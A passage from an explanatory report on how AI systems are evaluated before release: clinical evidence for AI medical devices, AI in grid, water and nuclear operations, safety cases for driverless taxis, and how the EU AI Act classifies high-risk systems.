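Only 29% gave any information on results by sex, and 23% by age. Developers may have done more than the public documents mention, but a hospital can't evaluate that unreported work when deciding whether to buy a product.

A later count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looks much worse. It found registered trials for 34 of the devices authorised up to December 2025. In three of these trials, the main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and to search PubMed, a database of medical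 papers.

The true number may be higher than three. The search for registrations covered only ClinicalTrials.gov, so it would have missed LungIMPACT, which is in a different registry. It also relied on links in the FDA's summaries, some of which the researchers could not open in full. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices, which suggests that many studies are missing from the registry links. A trial that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome would not count either. Even so, the true number would have to be dozens of times higher to cover a tenth of the devices.

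### Should every tool need a randomised trial?

Manufacturers brought most of these devices to the American market by showing that they were equivalent to an existing product, which does not usually require a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that regulators should demand more, but explain that companies resist because trials are expensive, investors reward quick clearance, and the software may be out of date by the time the results appear. RAPID ICH had this last problem even though its Danish test was much simpler than a trial. The scans dated from 2021, and when the results came out in January 2026, version 3.0 had already replaced the version tested.

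A trial can need a very large number of patients if the outcome it measures is death. Suppose that 30% of patients with a bleed die, and that software that reads scans would reduce this to 28%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 16,000 patients with bleeds. If 7.5% of scans show a bleed, the trial would need about 215,000 scans. The Danish hospital did 880 in three months, so it would need about 60 years. For software that only sharpens an image or measures an organ, a trial of that size would make little sense.

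Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its product on varied stored data and report the results by group. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients. After clearance, it would run a trial at several hospitals with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. This would answer the complaint about delay, since the largest study would come after the product was on sale. But 2,000 emergency scans would include only about 150 bleeds, far too few to detect a plausible change in deaths. A trial of the scan reader would have to use an outcome that can be measured in more patients, such as time to treatment.

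A trial that tests a way of working can remain useful after the AI version it used becomes obsolete. The LungIMPACT trial found that faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis because patients were waiting for CT appointments, and a more accurate version of qXR would not shorten that wait. Accuracy changes between versions, but a hospital can check it with a silent trial, which is much cheaper. Kwong and colleagues' first silent trial took five months.

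## How is AI assessed before it helps to run power grids, water systems and nuclear plants?

Engineers can rarely try out an untested AI on a live grid or plant, so they rely on simulators and surround the AI with conventional equipment that limits the damage it can do. How much they need to prove about the AI depends on whether it makes forecasts, gives advice or controls equipment directly.

### What does AI do in these systems?

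Machine learning can make grid operators' forecasts more accurate, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT. If a demand forecast is too low, too few power stations may be ready, but operators usually have hours to notice and reserves to call on.

Tools such as GridOptions advise grid operators on how to reroute power. NESO, which operates Britain's grid, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had similar tools partly developed and in use. In most cases, a support team runs the tool and passes its advice to the control room.

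Direct control is rarer, but Swissgrid, Switzerland's national grid operator, now uses it. Supply and demand must match at every moment to keep the grid at 50 hertz, and Swissgrid buys balancing energy when they don't. Its Optimizer software used to recommend what to buy. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how, between January and May 2025, a team turned it into an autopilot that decides how much energy the grid needs and activates that energy. Operators still review the results, but a mistake can now take effect before anyone sees it.

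In waterworks and factories, small computers called controllers run the pumps and valves. Some controllers already use small trained models to spot anomalies or keep a process in a safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners from six other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. Language models are mostly used in the offices, on data exported from the plant.

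An AI that only gives advice can also be dangerous. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of an AI that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demands on its safety systems. The regulators rate an AI system by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. A person who has time to check the output thoroughly can catch a serious error. If there is no time, the AI has to be right or another system has to contain the mistake.

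### How does the N-1 test work?

Grid operators already stress-test their plans using the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the city uses 180 MW, each line carries 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, so the grid passes. If the city uses 240 MW, each line carries 80, which is within its limit, but if one fails, the other two must carry 120 each. They overload, disconnect automatically and leave the city without power. The lines can therefore supply only 200 MW securely, although their combined capacity is 300 MW.

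German grid operators pay for measures such as changing the output of power stations to keep the grid N-1 secure (Lindner, 2026). Rerouting power by switching costs far less, so operators want an AI that can find good switching actions.

Suppose the city uses 180 MW again, and the AI suggests splitting its substation in two to relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. Two lines now supply one half of the city and the third supplies the other, with each half using 90 MW. The lines carry 45, 45 and 90 MW, all within their limits. But if the third line fails, half the city loses power, so the suggestion fails N-1.

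Engineers can check an AI's suggestion for a power grid without knowing how the AI reached it. A conventional simulator removes each element of the grid in turn and recalculates the power flows. This takes a lot of computing if the AI has many options. A common test grid with 14 substations has 20 lines and 203 possible switching actions, so checking every action against the loss of every line takes 4,060 calculations for a single moment. Real transmission grids are much larger, with thousands of nodes.

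*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, checks the plans a tool proposes for arranging nine substations. The tool first makes quick, approximate calculations for every permitted arrangement. It discards arrangements in which losing one element would cut off part of the grid, then narrows the rest to 20 to 30 plans for the next day. TenneT's usual simulator tests these plans in full, both with everything working and with each element out in turn, and an operator chooses among them. Simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

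The full search took too long for daily use, and operators would have struggled to understand a new set of plans every evening. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it planned to update about once a month after a review with the operators. A fixed shortlist is also easier to assess, because engineers can test the same few plans on many past days.

The first version of GridOptions uses search and calculation, with no learned model. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how good a learned model's suggestions would be, though the same simulator could check those suggestions.

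A plan that passes N-1 can still be unsafe, because the calculation uses forecasts, which may be wrong, and the criterion does not cover a storm that brings down two lines at once. Viebahn and colleagues also list checks on voltage, stability and real-time data as future work.

### How well does AI run a simulated grid?

An AI that works in real time must also respond after something fails. Researchers compared such systems in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions between 2019 and 2023. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on the late 2020 competition. Each AI had to prevent a blackout in each of 24 simulated weeks, acting every five minutes. A score of 0 meant doing no better than an AI that never acted, and 80 meant getting through every week.

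One part of the competition tested robustness on a grid with 59 lines. A program attacked the grid by disconnecting heavily loaded lines at random times. The winner, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 59. Nine of the 24 weeks were too difficult for any AI to get through, and most of those were in the colder months, when demand is high. The other part varied the share of renewable energy. Each week with 17% or 22% renewables was manageable for at least one AI, but seven weeks with 27% or 32% were too difficult for all of them.

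The test conditions explain some of these failures. Marot and colleagues judged that two of the nine weeks were almost impossible to manage with the controls available, and that three of the seven began with too many overloads to fix.

The organisers also compared scores with and without attacks:

| AI | Did it train with attacks? | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Yes | 71 | 61 |
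| Second place | Yes | 64 | 52 |
| Third place | Yes | 74 | 45 |
| Entry from an earlier competition | No | 58 | 19 |

The AI that had never trained with attacks lost the most points. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, take this as a sign that such training makes an AI more robust. But the four AIs also differed in design, and the third-placed one lost 29 points despite its training. A test without attacks would have ranked it first.

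In one December week, the winning AI survived the loss of a major line by making 20 changes in four hours, some in sequences too complex for human operators to study easily. It failed after a later attack that Marot and colleagues thought a human could probably have handled. They concluded that the AI would be better as an assistant than as an autonomous controller. Their evidence for the comparison with humans is weak because they don't report a human attempting that week, and elsewhere they list it as almost impossible.

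Entries could do well without machine learning. In the renewables part, a conventional program that simulated 200 chosen actions came second, with 49 points to the winner's 51. The top ten entries in both parts, including those that used machine learning, all simulated actions before choosing one.

These competitions do not fully test N-1. An AI could leave the grid unable to survive the loss of a particular line and still score well if the attacker never chose that line. Assessors would need to count blackouts and also run the N-1 calculation on every grid state the AI's actions produce.

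Later tests used different attacks. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a competition with about one attack a day, which was more likely to hit a heavily loaded line. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the attacker can disconnect up to three lines at once in the hardest setting. The researchers set aside only five weeks per grid for the final test, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, an AI that survived all five could still fail in up to 45% of weeks.

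*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports much better results on the grid with 14 substations. The best AI kept the power on for an average of 98.4% of a four-week test, compared with 10.5% when no action was taken. If its failures came halfway through on average, it would still have a blackout in about 3% of tests. The 98.4% also overstates typical performance, because it averages the peak scores from four training runs. But a grid that collapses in three days if nobody acts is under unusual strain, so a real one should fail less often.

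An AI can also fail because its data are wrong. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes tests that altered the measurements an AI received, but not the simulated grid itself. With random errors and missing readings, the AI usually kept the grid running for more than 90% as long as with correct data. Changes of up to 10% per reading, calculated to mislead the AI, did little more harm. But when a second AI learned when and how to attack, the grid ran for less than 30% as long as with correct data.

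That last result is a serious warning, though basic checks might block some of the attacks, because the attacking AI could set a reading to zero or to a huge number, which is easier to notice than a 10% change. Tjhay and colleagues don't set a pass mark for the AI. They propose agreeing thresholds with the people who make the decisions.

### How can engineers reduce what they have to prove?

The nuclear regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. They therefore suggest getting much of the safety from the equipment around the AI. Their claims are a little too strong, because statistical testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate, though rarely one low enough for a nuclear plant.

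An independent protection system can greatly reduce the testing an AI needs. Suppose a plant can accept one dangerous overpressure in 10,000 years. If the AI's controls were the only safeguard, engineers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the plant meets this limit. If a separate shutdown system works in 999 out of 1,000 emergencies, the AI could cause an emergency once in ten years and the plant would still meet the limit. Engineers would then need only about 30 years without an emergency, which they could run in a simulator if it were accurate enough.

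The calculation no longer holds if the AI and the shutdown system rely on the same pressure sensor, because one bad reading could mislead the AI and also prevent the shutdown. The AI must also cause emergencies only rarely. If it caused one a month, the same plant would have a dangerous overpressure about every 83 years.

Engineers can also limit what the AI may do. For example, a water company could let an AI adjust the chlorine dose while a conventional controller rejects any value outside a safe range. The company would no longer have to prove that the AI never requests an extreme dose, but it would still have to test for harmful choices within the range, such as keeping the dose at the minimum when the river is unusually dirty.

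CISA recommends having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. This fallback helps only if people notice the problem in time and still know how to run the plant without the AI. Operators who rarely do so may lose the skill, and those who have seen the AI work well for months may stop checking it. Assessors should therefore also test the handover, for instance by turning the AI off during a simulated emergency.

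Before giving an AI control, operators can run it alongside the existing system and compare its choices with their own. Swissgrid's Optimizer at first only made recommendations, but busy operators hardly used it, so interns came in to help. Steiner, a communications manager at Swissgrid, gives no error rates from this period. A silent trial could have recorded every recommendation, whether or not anyone followed it.

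### Why is so little evidence public?

Few AI systems are in use to help run power grids, water systems or nuclear plants. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes the first AI tools in grid control rooms as still assisting operators, and the nuclear regulators report limited experience with AI in safety roles. There is even less evidence on water systems.

Security is probably another reason why outsiders can examine many results from simplified grids but few from real ones. CISA tells operators to protect network diagrams and safety information because attackers value them. Publishing a full stress test of a real grid would show attackers which lines to target. Tjhay and colleagues could publish a map of the readings that most easily misled their AI because their grid was a standard test model.

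### What do sector bodies ask for?

CISA and its partners advise operators to test AI first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that may include real controllers, and only then on the live plant. They recommend limiting what AI can control without a human involved, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary, including for the water utilities that received it through WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

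NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, according to the American Public Power Association. The paper is not binding, so it can't require an assessment. But NERC's reliability standards are mandatory under the Federal Power Act, and they apply whatever software an operator uses. An operator who follows bad AI advice is still responsible for keeping the grid secure.

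In April 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, began work on an AI guide for critical infrastructure with a concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). According to *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (ANSI, 2026), the guide will set out practices for operators to consider, so it will not make assessment compulsory. The EU's AI Act, however, is binding law and covers AI safety components in critical infrastructure.

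The three nuclear regulators state that their joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. Existing nuclear rules still require operators to show that they have adequately controlled the risks of their plants, including any from AI. For an AI adviser in a reactor control room, the regulators would expect the operator to identify the existing standards that apply, look for gaps in them and find other ways to manage the remaining risk.

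Regulators have also worked with industry to practise assessing a hypothetical AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data, as OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes. The regulators concluded that an AI's explanations of its output are not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety, and that independent layers of protection remain essential. They also called for standards on how to verify and validate AI in nuclear plants.

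## How is the evidence turned into a decision to release?

By the time a driverless taxi is nearly ready for release, its developer may have hazard tables, crash statistics, simulation results and thousands of pages of test reports. Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to justify releasing it. In many industries, the developer first sets out the evidence in a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

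### A safety case for a driverless taxi

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Its writers start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly. They often draw the safety case as a tree.

For the taxi, the top claim could be "The taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers, with nobody at the wheel, on the mapped roads of one city in ordinary weather." The three claims below it can cover the vehicle's equipment, its driving and the running of the service. These are the layers Waymo uses, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

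| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Faults in the equipment do not create an unacceptable risk | Fault trees, and track tests in which engineers disable a brake or a sensor |
| The taxi drives safely | Simulated conflicts, including lanes closed for roadworks, and road tests with a safety driver |
| The company runs the service safely | Maintenance records, and drills in which staff rescue a stranded car |

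The argument is that these layers cover every source of hazard, so the taxi is acceptably safe if all three claims are true. Real cases are much bigger. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses a case with 317 elements for an adaptive cruise control system.

Suppose a reviewer notices that every simulated lane closure had a barrier or a lit arrow, while the city's road crews often use only cones. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The simulations no longer support the claim that the taxi wouldn't enter a closed lane, although the doubt doesn't show that it would. Hawkins calls this undercutting. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of the taxi driving between the cones.

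Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the driving claim and the top claim both count as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt. The company could test the taxi with cones, change its software or keep it off roads with closures. Hawkins also accepts a plan to monitor the system in use as an answer to some doubts. That would be a poor answer here, because the company might not learn of the problem until a taxi was already among the road workers.

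### How does AMLAS argue for a learned component?

The claim about driving depends partly on learned models, such as the one that detects pedestrians. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers one such model. It has six stages, each of which adds a piece of the argument:

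1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the car needs from the model. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the model must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near it. They can ask less of the model if a conventional sensor provides a backup.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this need into measurable targets. The model might have to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any pose and in all the lighting the car will meet.
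3. **Data.** They specify what the data must cover, then collect separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several models, record their decisions and choose the model that best meets the requirements.
5. **Verification.** Engineers check the chosen model against the requirements, using the verification data.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the larger system and test the two together.

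The developers must not see the verification data, or they could tune the model to pass it, as with the scan reader's 300 stored scans. The people who collect this data should look for realistic cases that might make the model fail.

No data set can cover everything. In one of the guide's examples, a model must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The engineers have to identify the missing combinations and argue that the gaps are acceptable. They also have to check whether the data are balanced. The guide criticises a model that predicts kidney failure because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men.

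The safety requirements for the whole car, not AMLAS, determine how safe the model has to be, so an accuracy of 0.93 could be adequate in one design and dangerous in another. The 2021 guide focuses on models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits a scan reader or a pedestrian detector better than a language model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

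### What does UL 4600 ask for?

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety case of a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the standard lists claims the maker must argue for but does not prescribe the tests. For example, to claim that the car perceives its surroundings well enough, the maker must report at least how often it misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The standard also has long lists of unusual conditions for the maker to consider.

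*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". A company could set itself an easy target and meet it, so reviewers need to judge the target as well as the evidence. The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle, which matters because 200 hazards that each injure one person per billion miles would together injure 20 people per 100 million miles.

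The maker must also track safety performance indicators after release to keep the safety case valid, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024). For the taxi, one indicator could be the number of closed lanes it enters per million miles. If the rate exceeded the limit assumed in the safety case, the company would have to act.

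### How safe is safe enough?

"Acceptably safe" has several competing meanings. The invented figures below are serious injuries per 100 million miles for a taxi as designed and for the same taxi with an extra sensor that detects pedestrians.

| Driver | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sober, attentive human | 42 | 13 | 55 |
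| Taxi | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Taxi with the extra sensor | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Five common tests give different answers:

| Test | Taxi | Taxi with the extra sensor |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing system (average human drivers) | Pass | Pass |
| Better than a competent human | Fail | Fail |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Fail | Pass, if no other affordable measure remains |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Disputable | Easier to defend |
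| Benefit outweighs risk | Depends on the trips | Depends on the trips |

One test requires a new system to be **at least as good as the existing system**, and the result depends on what counts as the existing system. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the French version, known as GAMAB, as a comparison with existing or previous systems. If the company's last release caused 65 injuries per 100 million miles, the taxi, at 70, would be safer than human drivers but worse than the system it replaces. A related test, positive risk balance, requires a lower rate than human drivers at each level of injury, so fewer broken arms can't compensate for more deaths. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also multiplies the system's rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the taxi's rate becomes 105 and it fails,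 while the version with the sensor passes with an adjusted rate of 90.

**Better than a competent human** is a harder test, because drunk and distracted drivers raise the average injury rate. People who favour an easier test can reply that the taxi will replace average drivers, and that rejecting it would leave 30 more people seriously injured per 100 million miles.

The British principle **"as low as reasonably practicable"** (ALARP) requires a company to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the sensor costs 2 cents a mile, or $2 million per 100 million miles, and prevents ten serious injuries over that distance. Preventing each injury costs $200,000. If society would pay $1 million to prevent one, the company has to fit the sensor, even though the taxi is already safer than the average driver. By itself, the principle could allow a very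 dangerous car that was too expensive to improve, so British regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk.

The car industry usually defines safety as the **absence of unreasonable risk**, meaning that no risk remains that society would find unacceptable in the circumstances. This definition sets no numerical limit, so assessors need other tests to apply it.

Medical regulators often ask whether a treatment's **benefits outweigh its risks**, because a treatment can be worth its side effects. For the taxi, the answer depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. If half its miles are trips nobody would otherwise have made, 100 million taxi miles replace only 50 million human-driven miles. Serious injuries then rise from 50 to 70, and someone has to judge whether the extra trips are worth the 20 additional injuries.

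The taxi without the sensor also makes one group worse off. It reduces total serious injuries by 30% but raises injuries to pedestrians and cyclists from 20 to 25. Passengers get most of the benefit, while people who never chose to ride in the taxi bear more risk. A test based only on total injuries would approve it. UN and EU rules for automated vehicles use human driving as their baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. A separate limit for each group would prevent one group from being put at greater risk for the benefit of others, though it could also block a car that would save many lives overall.

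### How does Waymo decide?

Companies have not agreed on a method for deciding when a driverless car is ready, according to Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025). Waymo itself uses twelve criteria. Six predict how the car will drive:

- how well it avoids collisions when other road users cause a conflict
- how often it will crash, by severity
- how often it will stop or get stranded in a bad place
- how well it obeys traffic rules
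- how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it handles situations that could cause severe injuries

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, software bugs, the handling of known risks and monitoring on the road.

Waymo uses more than one of the tests above. It compares the car's predicted crash rates with those of human drivers, but in simulated conflicts it compares the car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. The hypothetical taxi might do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. The separate check on pedestrians and cyclists should also show that the taxi leaves them worse off.

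Each method has an owner, who reports the results for the new release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a bad result. It can approve a release with conditions, such as a gradual rollout, a limit on total miles or fewer miles in a city with difficult weather. A mileage limit doesn't make any single ride safer, but it reduces how many people could be hurt if the assessment is wrong.

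Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one reliable number, so Waymo weighs the results by judgement. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. This flexibility is useful when one measurement is faulty, but it also allows a company to explain away a real warning. The paper gives no numerical targets and describes only internal reviewers, so readers can't check from it whether a particular release deserved approval.

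### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

People write a safety case to show that a system is safe, and people who look for support for a conclusion usually find some. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, considers this confirmation bias a central weakness of safety cases. According to Hawkins, she also objects that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when it can no longer improve the product, and that they treat it as paperwork.

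The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The inquiry also found that BAE Systems had left many hazards "Open" or "Unclassified" and deliberately did not tell its customer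 how many, as quoted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, he recalled that the inquiry had recommended renaming them "Risk Cases".

Leveson has also written that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because a disaster such as Piper Alpha can lead an industry to adopt them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that companies always wait until the end of development to write safety cases, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

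Hawkins's remedy is to make the people writing a safety case argue against it. Each time they divide a claim, they must list the ways the argument could be wrong and deal with each one before continuing. In his example, the safety case for an insulin pump covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. While looking for challenges, the writers find a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials and add a fourth hazard. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often real writers would find what they had missed.

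Independent review is another defence. At Waymo, one team runs the evaluations, a separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. But having an independent adviser did not prevent the failure of the Nimrod safety case. Reviewers need to see the unresolved hazards and the original evidence, because a summary may leave out what they should worry about.

Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. If they are 95% confident in each of the taxi's three claims, and the claims are independent, they can be only about 86% confident that all three are true. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work on such cases. The interviewees most often relied on review, lists of doubts and checklists, and they distrusted numerical methods. They had some reason for this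 distrust, because when two researchers tried to reproduce published examples of confidence calculations, they mostly failed or got implausible results. A simpler method is to count how many doubts have been resolved, such as nine out of ten. The count is easy to understand, but the remaining doubt could be a serious one, such as the one about the cones.

### How well do reviewers find flaws?

The developer usually reviews its own safety case before an authority decides whether to accept it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes this review as slow and mostly manual, and says it is harder when the people who wrote the safety case assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

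Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two people independently look for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases, two about air traffic and one about a store for radioactive waste. One passage was meant to show that the design of a training programme for flight crews was valid, but only one of its four supporting statements concerned validity. The others showed only that parts of the programme had been specified.

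The two reviewers found 45 flaws in total, but only 8 were flagged by both. Part of the gap arose because one reviewer stopped marking a faulty step that recurred many times in a single document. Even without that whole category, only 4 of the remaining 29 flaws were flagged by both.

One reviewer found 27 flaws and the other found 26, but only 8 were found by both. If they had searched independently and every flaw had been equally easy to find, a standard estimate of the true total would be 27 × 26 ÷ 8, or about 88, and they would have missed about half. This estimate is rough because the two sometimes disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and the study was not designed to measure reviewers' skill. None of the cases was for an AI product. Still, the small overlap is a good reason to use more than one reviewer.

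Software that checks logic would not have helped much. Graydon notes in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that none of the seven kinds of flaw in the study was purely an error of logical form. In his example, a program given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers "proves" that the Desert Bank is next to a river, whereas a person would notice at once that "bank" has two meanings.

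Language models can take meaning into account, so researchers are using them to suggest doubts about safety cases. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* examines 171 such suggestions for two industrial safety cases. One is the objection that the safety argument for the system protecting CERN's Large Hadron Collider relies entirely on one set of monitors to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam. Reviewers still have to separate serious doubts like this from trivial ones, and the paper also describes an attempt to automate some of that work.

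## Which laws require an assessment across sectors?

UL 4600 is voluntary and Waymo chose its own criteria for releasing software, but some laws make an assessment compulsory, and a few of these cover many industries. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must assess the risks, test the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

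As of December 2026, those duties do not yet apply to any system. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a week earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Secondary sources give different dates for the amendment's adoption, probably because the process had several steps. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June, the Council of national governments approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and came into force on 27 July.

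### How does a system become high-risk?

One route is through product law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
- The product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. This is the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements before it goes on sale.

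The other route depends on what the AI is used for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants and scoring people for loans. One entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The scan reader is regulated through the product route. Software that helps diagnose patients is a medical device, and EU device law requires an outside review of most such software. The scan reader might also fall under Annex III, which includes triage systems for emergency patients, because it influences whose scan a radiologist reads first. Under the amendment, a system in both categories follows the procedure in its product law, but the amendment does not specify which of the two start dates applies.

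| System | Why it could be high-risk | Who assesses it under the Act | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | It is a medical device that needs outside review | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless taxi | Its driving software is a safety component of a vehicle | Nobody, because vehicle law governs the approval | No date in the Act |
| Grid adviser | It may be a safety component in electricity supply | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

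### Is the grid adviser a safety component?

Under the amended Article 3, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The amendment narrowed the first criterion, so a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, performance optimisation and quality control.

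A provider could truthfully describe the grid adviser either as a way to save money, which sounds like optimisation, or as a way to stop lines overloading, which sounds like safety.

The choice of words does not decide how a system is classified, because another new paragraph brings back into scope any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A bad suggestion could black out a region, but only if the operator and the N-1 calculation both failed to catch it. The Act does not specify how far a provider may take such safeguards into account. The new paragraph also omits property, which the definition in Article 3 includes, so it is unclear how to classify an advisory system that could damage a transformer but would not hurt anyone.

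Recital 55 of the 2024 Act, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, makes this harder. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. Read literally, this could exclude an AI that balances supply and demand on a grid, since the grid would depend on it, even though its failure could do far more harm than a broken monitor. But recitals are not binding, and the part of the definition about dangerous failures supports including such an AI.

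Article 6(3) also exempts a system from the high-risk category if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III but poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider judges this itself, but it must document its reasons before release, register the system and show the reasons to the authorities if they ask. A provider could reasonably argue for this exemption if all its system's suggestions go through a full simulation before an operator sees them. It would also be taking a legal risk, because the fine for breaching the duties for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

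### Why does the Act leave vehicles and aircraft to their own laws?

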